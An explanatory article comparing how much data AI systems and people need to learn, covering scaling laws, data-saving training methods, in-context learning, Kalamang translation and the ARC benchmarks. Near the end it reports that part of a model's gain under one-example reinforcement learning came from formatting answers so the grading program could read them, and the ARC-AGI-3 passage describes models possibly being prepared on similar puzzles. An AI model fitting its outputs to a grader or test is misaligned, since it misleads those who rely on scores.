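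The researchers compared the efficiency of EMPA with that of 300 people on 90 simple games, using a measure that combined the share of levels won with how quickly they were won. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN, a close relative of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve the first two.

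EMPA is strong evidence that suitable priors can make a machine learn quickly, but its priors fit these games unusually well. It described rules using part of the language the games were written in, and it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It also isn't a deep learning system. Priors about objects weren't enough by themselves, because when the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random exploration, it failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before the player can discover how to win.

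Pretraining can also supply prior knowledge, without anyone having to write the assumptions by hand. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, all trained to reason step by step, on games of the same family. The models read each object's colour and position as text, chose a move and learned in context from the history of play. Most needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. DDQN and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more, even though EfficientZero V2 does so well on Atari 100k.

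People solved 75 per cent of the levels, the best language model 65 per cent and the weakest 11 per cent. The models had general hints about such games and a limit on steps, while people had one minute per level. Some models repeated their first winning route even after their output mentioned a shorter one. Still, not counting pretraining, a language model can learn some new games about as quickly as a person, so much of DDQN's slowness comes from starting with random parameters.

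### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or some 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, about 330,000 times the teenager's distance. Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion miles with a system that drives under a person's supervision, about 17 million times the teenager's distance.

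The teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Even counting those years, Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. At 14 waking hours a day, 16 years is about 80,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's mileage amounts to roughly 4,000 times as many hours, which fits his estimate, but Waymo's amounts to only about 80 times as many. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would bring its total closer to his range.

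However, mileage is only a rough guide to how much data a car needs to learn to drive. Many of those miles came after the cars could already drive, and an uneventful hour on a motorway adds little useful data. The cars must also perform better than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, who is still a beginner, because a fleet of thousands has to handle emergencies that most drivers never meet.

Byrnes agrees that comparing the teenager's lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but argues that a fair comparison would still favour the teenager. He says that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours of driving. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

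One possible answer is that such a system would be too large for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. Synapses and parameters are only crudely comparable, but a small network probably needs more examples than a large one to reach the same skill. The lack of a world model is a less likely explanation, since both companies already train their driving systems inside learned simulations.

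Byrnes rejects the explanation based on size, and the memory limit does not refute his main point. The limit applies to the computer in the car, but a developer could train a much larger model in a data centre and test it in a simulator. If size were the whole explanation, such a model should be able to learn to drive from general experience and about 20 hours of driving. Byrnes's critics think such a system may be possible, but they have no working example.

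## Can larger models and better training methods close the gap?

Developers can get the same performance from less text by building a larger network or using more computing power to train on the available text. But to close the gap with humans in language, these methods would have to cut the amount of text needed by a factor of ten thousand or more.

### Larger networks and fewer examples

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the larger ones needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Loss measures the prediction error that training reduces, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

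The finding suggests that people may learn efficiently because their brains are so large, an explanation people often link to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. A lifetime lasts only two or three billion seconds, so the brain's 150 trillion or so synapses amount to tens of thousands for every second of experience. Language models, by contrast, have more training data than parameters. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. If size explains human efficiency, deep learning may lack only scale, and a developer could match that efficiency by building a network as large as a brain.

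Developers had good reasons not to try to make models learn from less data, since text was cheap and computing power was expensive. A large network costs more to train and to run each time someone uses it, so companies often choose a smaller one and train it on far more text.

### What an infinitely large network would save

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

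L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

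Because the formula simply adds the two terms, it limits how much data a larger network can save. In an infinitely large network, the second term disappears. The data can then shrink from D to a smaller amount, D′, until the third term has grown enough to bring the loss back to where it was:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b

Dividing both sides by B/D^b and taking the root gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + (A/N^a)/(B/D^b))^(1/b)

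A model is compute-optimal if its size and data give the lowest loss for the compute used in training. For such a model, the saving depends only on the exponents. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and at the best balance a small shift between size and data doesn't change the loss, which means a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The ratio inside the brackets is then b/a, or 0.82, and the saving is 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, after finding that the published values did not match the original data well, and their constants give a saving of about 7.

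Many models are not compute-optimal, and a small model trained on a lot of text has more to gain. The table applies the same arithmetic to two Llama 3.1 models, assuming each was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Starting point | Data saved by infinite size, 2022 constants | Data saved by infinite size, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 405 billion parameters | 5-fold | 11-fold |
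| 8 billion parameters | 55-fold | 166-fold |

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and estimates the saving for a compute-optimal model at a factor of about ten. He adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result. The starting point can change the size of the saving a good deal, as the last row shows, but not enough to close the gap. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 55 leaves about 270 billion, or 200 billion words, which is still 2,000 times the BabyLM allowance for a thirteen-year-old. Dividing by 166 leaves nearly 700 times the allowance.

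A network as large as a brain would achieve more than half of the 8.5-fold saving in data. With one parameter for each synapse, it would be 30 times as large as a frontier model, if Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters is right. By the 2022 formula, it would need about a fifth as much data as a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion parameters. If it trained on only 100 million words, it would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model with 50 million parameters trained on 1.1 billion tokens. That smaller model would be less than half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

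### Does the formula apply to a brain?

Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, which suggests that counting synapses may understate the brain's size. Byrnes replies that much of this detail may not matter to the neuron's function. Engineers need a complicated model to describe a real transistor, although in a computer it only switches on and off. This dispute matters for the brain-sized network but not for the infinite one, which already allows any number of parameters per synapse.

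The equation's form is a more serious weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, while a brain-sized network trained on the words a child hears would have more than a million parameters per token. That far outside the fitted range, the equation's predictions could be too high or too low.

The closest experiments still fall far short of a brain's ratio of parameters to data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of text, with up to seven parameters per token, 140 times the compute-optimal ratio. With ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it fitted the details of its training text too closely. With better settings, larger models kept improving, but the gains soon became small. The best ordinary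 training would need 2.09 times as much data to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and an estimated 2.29 times as much to match an infinitely large one.

In those runs, the error from limited size shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/N^0.34 in Hoffmann's formula. The formula's constants therefore depend on the training method and could change with a better one. The calculation is strong evidence that enlarging current models won't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out a different learning method that gets more from each token. Patel similarly concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

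Even this comparison is imperfect, because people are worse than language models at predicting the next token. A network may need an enormous amount of text to reach a very low loss, but a child learns to talk and reason without ever predicting text that well. The formula estimates the data needed for next-token prediction, and the human advantage may lie mostly in other abilities.

### Reading the same text again

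The simplest way to save text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion tokens of training. They found that up to four passes through a text are almost as useful as the same amount of fresh text, and that later passes are worth less and less. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

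distinct text × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where R is the number of passes after the first and R\* is about 15. Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 times the distinct text, and an unlimited number would be worth about 16 times. The saving is in text only, since four passes through one book take as much compute as one pass through four books of the same length.

The limit of 16 is probably too high for ordinary training. When Kim and colleagues repeated 200 million tokens too many times, the loss on new text began to rise, which the formula doesn't allow for. Muennighoff's team had also seen this, and left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

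### Discouraging memorisation and combining models

Kim and colleagues found two ways to get more out of repeated text. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, so the network is less able to memorise chance details of its training text. For their largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. The stronger decay produced the twofold saving described above.

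The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models are trained on the same text, but each starts from different random parameters and processes the text in a different order. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theoretical explanation for why ensembles help is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different models learn different ones.

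Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models needed 3.75 times less data than ordinary training. They estimated that infinitely many models of infinite size would need 5.17 times less, by fitting one curve to the number of models and another to their size.

To turn a loss into a data saving, researchers ask how much text ordinary training would need to match it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, which uses the same method, gives the curve for ordinary training. With D billion tokens, the best achievable loss is

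1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) takes this curve from Kim's experiments. The estimated limit for ensembles is a loss of 3.17. The formula gives that loss at about 1.07 billion tokens, 5.3 times the 200 million used, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Because the curve is shallow, a fall in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 counts as a fivefold saving in data. For a ten-thousandfold saving, the loss would have to fall to about 2.1, if the curve holds that far.

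Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings. The fitted curves suggest that the savings would continue at larger scales, but Qwen 3's training set is more than 20,000 times as large as their largest one.

Training the ensemble takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, as the team's rule of thumb implies, together they processed 16 billion tokens to learn from 200 million. Using the ensemble also means running every member. However, a single small model can learn from text that the ensemble generates, a technique called distillation. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83 per cent of the benefit of an ensemble eight times its size.

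The method can also reduce the text needed to continue training an existing model. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on all 73 billion tokens by an earlier team's method averaged 39.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in training text, but part of it comes from changing the earlier team's settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent on the same 4 billion tokens.

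### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text, with almost no limit on computing power. The model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The training text is about 75 million words, which is within the range a child might hear by the age of thirteen.

In March 2026, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Its ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. The best loss continued to fall afterwards. It went from 3.402 for the starting model on 26 February to 3.045 on 19 March and 3.001 on 23 April.

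Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, lowered the loss to 2.987 and put the saving at 12.9-fold. Most of them work at Q Labs, which runs the contest. They create new members of the ensemble by continuing to train an existing model, so not every member has to start from random parameters. Training makes large adjustments at first and then smaller ones, until the model settles on a solution. The researchers save a copy, make the adjustments large again to move the model away from that solution, and let it settle on a different one. Each new copy also learns from the probabilities that the previous copy gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. Finally, the researchers use a short test on separate text to set how much weight each copy's predictions get.

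The best result came from five such runs, which together made 960 passes through the text and produced 480 saved copies. In a smaller comparison, the method needed about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that made 256.

The model scored 49 per cent on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25, and 68 per cent on questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing would score 50. Increasing the gain in data efficiency from tenfold to 12.9-fold raised the average over three tests by less than two points. So even with this gain, a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters has learned rather little about the world.

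The tenfold saving in data takes a great deal of compute. The April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, roughly 30,000 times the compute of a single pass with a small standard model. Training on ten times as much fresh text would take about a hundred times that model's compute, if its size grew in proportion to the data. By this rough estimate, making do with less text took about 300 times as much compute as training on the additional text would have.

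More compute explains only part of the progress. A separate part of the contest limits entrants to eight chips for an hour. The loss there fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, through changes such as reshuffling the text before each pass, running some layers several times and averaging the parameters from different points in training. Q Labs acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the winning techniques will work with more data.

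### Writing new text from old

Another approach is to generate extra training text from the existing text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly use the fact that two documents may explain the same idea in different ways. Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining in 2025 to make use of such connections. The method first finds pairs of similar documents in the training set and trains a model to write the second document of each pair from the first. The model then writes new related documents for originals throughout the set, and these are added to the training text alongside the originals.

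Yang's team tested this on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, a much larger scale than the ensemble experiments. The method beat plain repetition and, at best, achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much distinct text. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, that is equivalent to having about six times as much text (20^0.6). The team compared models trained on the same number of tokens, but didn't count the compute needed to find the pairs, train the writer and generate the documents.

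How developers arrange generated text also matters. In the megadocs experiments, long synthetic documents reduced loss on tests with long passages more than simple rephrasings did, and their benefit showed fewer signs of levelling off.

### Practising on patterns without words

In 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to prepare a language model for ordinary training on text by first training it on data that contain no language. They used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. At every step, each cell takes a new symbol that depends on its neighbours, and all the cells follow the same rule. The team generated each rule with a small random network and used a file-compression program to select runs of suitable complexity. They then turned the grids into sequences of tokens for the model to predict. Because the rule keeps changing, the model can't memorise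 the answers and has to work out each rule from the part of the sequence it has already seen.

Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model first on 164 million automaton tokens lowered its perplexity by 5.7 per cent. Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Models also learned about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and training first on automaton tokens even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

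Later work casts doubt on this advantage. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and found a 5.4 per cent improvement from the automata. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token in the model. This change alone improved the model trained without automata by 9 per cent and eliminated the automata's advantage. They had not searched again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so this test alone could have understated the method's benefit.

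In a second set of experiments, Stern and colleagues tuned both the ordinary model and the one first trained on automata or nested brackets. With only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the first stage helped, even against the best version of the ordinary model, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When the first stage counted toward a fixed compute budget, they never got a lower loss than by using the whole budget for text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. In a larger test, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, the first stage didn't help either.

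One possible reason is forgetting. The models became worse at predicting the artificial patterns as soon as training on text began. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language.

The small benefit at 50 to 100 million tokens is still interesting because a child hears about that much language. It suggests that practice on meaningless patterns can prepare a network to learn language from limited data, much as simulated retinal waves prepared networks for vision. But the effect is far too small and disappears too early to explain a thousandfold difference.

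### Do the savings multiply?

Some training methods still help when combined with others. In Kim's experiments, strong weight decay brought the estimated data saving to 2.29 times, and combining models raised it to 5.17 times. In the Slowrun, learning from earlier copies of the model lowered the loss a little, from 3.028 to 3.003, when the other techniques were already in use.

Other savings overlap. The Slowrun's 12.9-fold figure already includes the gains from repetition, strong weight decay, ensembles and distillation, so multiplying it by the figures for those methods would count the same gains twice. It also includes the gain from larger models, because the main Slowrun models have 18 parameters per token, about 360 times the compute-optimal ratio. The baselines differ too, since Kim's ordinary training already repeats its text as often as is useful, while the Slowrun's baseline seems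 to be a model that reads its text once.

Even if all the gains multiplied, they would not close the gap. Multiplying 8.5 for infinite model size, 12.9 for the Slowrun and 6 for synthetic documents gives a data saving of about 660-fold. That is about 15 times too small for a gap of ten thousand, and nearly 170 times too small for the 110,000-fold ratio between Llama 3.1's training text and a thirteen-year-old's words. Experiments so far support a saving of about tenfold, at small scales. The remaining shortfall is probably smaller for a single skill such as grammar.

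### Little progress, or little reason to save data?

Faster training alone does not refute Patel's claim that sample efficiency has not clearly improved in recent years. For example, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in 2025, a 19-fold gain. Entrants had plenty of fresh text, so they could cut the time by doing each calculation faster. Q Labs says some of the gain came from needing less text, but the record times don't show how much.

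The lack of progress may partly reflect a lack of effort. While developers could collect more text cheaply, they had little reason to use 300 times as much compute to avoid collecting it. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent. The Slowrun's rapid early gains also suggest that researchers had left easy improvements untried. Repetition, weight decay and ensembles are old techniques, and much of the gain came from using them more heavily than usual.

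This explanation works less well for the expert examples that companies buy for post-training. These are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to use fewer, yet they still buy the large numbers that Patel describes. How much data a trained model needs for a new task is a separate measurement, but the spending suggests that nobody has found an easy way to reduce it.

Patel is therefore probably right that recent progress has not come mainly from learning more from each example, though his evidence doesn't show that large data savings are impossible. Neglect of sample efficiency can plausibly explain about a factor of ten of the gap, because researchers have since reduced the data needed by roughly that much in small experiments. There is no comparable evidence that neglect explains the next factor of a hundred or a thousand.

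Growing compute will make the first tenfold saving easier to achieve. At fourfold growth a year, a 300-fold increase takes about four years. The same methods may not achieve a second tenfold saving with any amount of compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that covers both plentiful and fixed data. With a fixed body of text, the loss approaches a limit however much compute a developer adds, and the Slowrun's later records suggest diminishing returns. Between March and June, going from 256 passes with an ordinary ensemble to 960 with the improved method lowered the loss by only 0.06.

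## How much data does a trained model need for a new task?

Developers usually teach a new task to a pretrained model rather than to a network with random parameters. The model can often learn the task from a few examples in a prompt. Changing its parameters so that it keeps the skill usually takes far more data, though some experiments have needed very little.

### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a prompt contains these four lines:

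- The soup was cold. → florp
- The room was spotless. → mip
- The staff could not have been kinder. → mip
- Our train was two hours late. →

A capable language model will continue with "florp". It can't have memorised the answer, because the labels are invented. The earlier lines change only the network's temporary calculations, which determine its prediction for the last line.

One proposed explanation of how this works is induction heads, which raise the probability of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After the last arrow, such a head would make both "florp" and "mip" more probable, because they followed the three earlier arrows. To choose between them, the network also needs looser matching that gives more weight to sentences with similar meanings. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this explanation in 2022, after finding that in-context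 learning improves abruptly at the point in training when induction heads form. Their evidence was much stronger for small models than for large ones.

Another account, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues put forward in 2021, treats in-context learning as implicit inference. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of task, and the prompt is evidence about which one it is facing:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

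Suppose the model starts with a 20 per cent probability that the labels separate complaints from praise, 20 per cent that they alternate and 60 per cent that they are random. The third label rules out alternation. Random labels would produce this pattern a quarter of the time, so their weight falls from 0.60 to 0.15, while the complaints rule keeps its 0.20. The complaints rule now has a probability of 0.20/0.35, or 57 per cent, and the model gives "florp" a probability of about 79 per cent.

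The two accounts are compatible, since one describes a mechanism and the other describes what the calculation achieves. The inference account also explains why three examples are enough. The model learned what a complaint is in pretraining, so the examples only have to indicate which familiar distinction to use.

OpenAI's GPT-3 made learning from examples in the prompt widely known in 2020. Tom Brown and colleagues typically gave a model between 10 and 100 examples of a task, and found that larger models gained more from them. Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters can barely learn this way.

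Using an entirely new structure is harder. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads tokens produced by walking around a hidden map, then has to use the map to solve a new problem. Even frontier models that reason step by step did not fully solve it, although they did better when the map was a simple line. The models could learn the new problem's rule from examples when the researchers described the map explicitly, so the difficulty was in using a map they had inferred.

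### Translating from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to translate it from reference materials in the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar textbook, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The best models scored about 45 out of 100 in each direction on a measure of how closely the letters match a reference translation. A person who had studied the same materials scored 52 translating into English and 57 into Kalamang. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

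*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested a model's apparent ability to learn a language by studying its grammar. The study separated the grammar book's translated examples from its explanations. The table shows the results for a smaller version of Gemini 1.5, on a similar score that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
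|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 more pairs | 29,000 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations alone helped less than a word list one-ninth their length. When the examples included word-by-word grammar notes, adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by only 0.7 points. Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the improvement came from the examples.

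They also criticise the original comparison with a person. Each test had only 50 short, easy sentences, and the person may have learned from them during the test. In Google's study, the same person rated both the model's translations and their own. The book was written for linguists, so it would be a poor textbook for anyone.

Grammatical information did help on a different task, in which the model had to tell a correct Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. A systematic list of the language's features, such as its word order, gave results up to 8 percentage points better than the whole book.

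The dispute is more about what the model learned from than how much material it needed. Fewer than 20,000 words of examples nearly tripled its score in a language it had hardly encountered. A child learning a first language would learn very little from 20,000 words, but the model already knew English and dozens of other languages.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to measure this kind of learning. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees usually two to four pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, if coloured shapes are in the middle of the first grid and along the bottom edge of the second, the rule might be that shapes fall. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right.

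The original set, from 2019, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Language models made little progress on it for five years, then improved quickly once developers trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has longer chains of rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first set. By the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that another company built around a different model scored 54 per cent, at $30 per puzzle.

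High scores on these puzzles don't necessarily mean a model learns quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, describes how a developer could prepare a model for them. The model generates and solves similar puzzles, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Few puzzles would then be really new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. It found that Gemini 3, given only grids of numbers, used the test's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC.

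### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the controls do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects such as keys. They also rejected games that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

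The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which makes it a direct measure of sample efficiency within a game. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the level's score is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others.

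Suppose people need 10 actions for each of five levels. A model takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four and fails the fifth, so its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. Its weighted average is about 17 per cent, even though it finished four of the five levels.

The human baseline is demanding because, for each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

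When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent in a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had already shown that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points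 out, many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in that harness, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

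### Fast learning or wide preparation?

The results are good evidence that a deep learning system can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from as little play as a person needs. ARC Prize reports that Astra recorded each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation, then used the notes to plan. The private games also differ from the public ones by design. In an earlier experiment, researchers built a harness around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another, so preparing for some games is not enough to win all of them.

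But the score counts only actions within the game, not what the model learned beforehand or how long it reasons internally. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems built specially for the test, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Developers could have trained a model on thousands of other puzzle games between March and September. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise came from such practice and how much from a better general ability to learn.

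If Astra had broad practice beforehand, its efficiency would depend on how closely a new task resembles that practice. The result would still have value, because people also come to the games after years of play. These games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and most take people only a few minutes. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that real environments are more complex and open-ended.

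Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra used fewer actions than a person but cost roughly 19 times as much per completed game. The cost shows that a great deal of calculation went into choosing each action, but it doesn't make Astra less sample-efficient.

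Another objection is that people have an advantage on ARC because they already know how to see. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image network with 18 million parameters on about 400,000 pairs of grids from 400 kinds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and no other text or pictures. For each new puzzle, they trained it a little more on the few examples provided and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them. It solved 54.5 per cent of the puzzles, and a combination of such networks solved 60.4 per cent, about the same as the average person.

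Slightly more than half of the single network's score depended on assumptions about images. Hu and colleagues gained 27.7 percentage points by representing positions in two dimensions and teaching the network that a pattern stays the same when it moves or changes size. Most people have such assumptions long before they encounter an ARC puzzle, so people's success on these puzzles partly reflects what they already know about space.

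Vision is only part of the explanation, however, since the same network solved just 8.3 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that simply showing a language model the grids as pictures made it do worse than giving it text, because it handled individual cells less precisely. On ARC-AGI-3, the models received each frame as text, while people saw a picture. Any advantage from visual assumptions there would have gone to the human players, so this objection is no reason to discount Astra's result.

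### Skills that last

A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again, whereas a person who works out a game can still play it next week. Developers have to train a model further for it to keep a skill in its parameters. Patel's claim that each skill takes hundreds of human experts is about this further training.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that models practise each exercise far more than people do. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common method of reinforcement learning has the model attempt every problem hundreds or thousands of times. He sees the same pattern in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

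Some experiments seem to contradict him. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta turned a pretrained model into a fairly good assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of questions and answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training it on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

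Training on any one of many other problems also raised the score by about 30 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology.

### What one example teaches

One of the training problems that worked best for Wang and colleagues was to calculate the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model usually set up the equation correctly, and it gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58 per cent of attempts. The answer used for training was 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

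The model still practiced a great deal, making 1,024 attempts at the same problem at every step. Its accuracy on that problem stopped rising before step 100, after roughly 100,000 attempts. Between steps 100 and 1,540, its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points, and by the end it had attempted the problem about 1.6 million times. Training was extremely sample-efficient in the number of problems it used, but it took far more attempts than any student would need.

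Much of the gain did not depend on the problem's answer. When the researchers rewarded only variety in the model's output, its score rose 27 points to 63.4 per cent within 20 steps, compared with the full gain of 38 points. Some of the improvement, with one problem or with many, came from learning to format answers so that the grading program could read them. The gain also varied between models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained only 5 points from the sail problem, though this was more than the 2 points it gained from all 1,209 problems.

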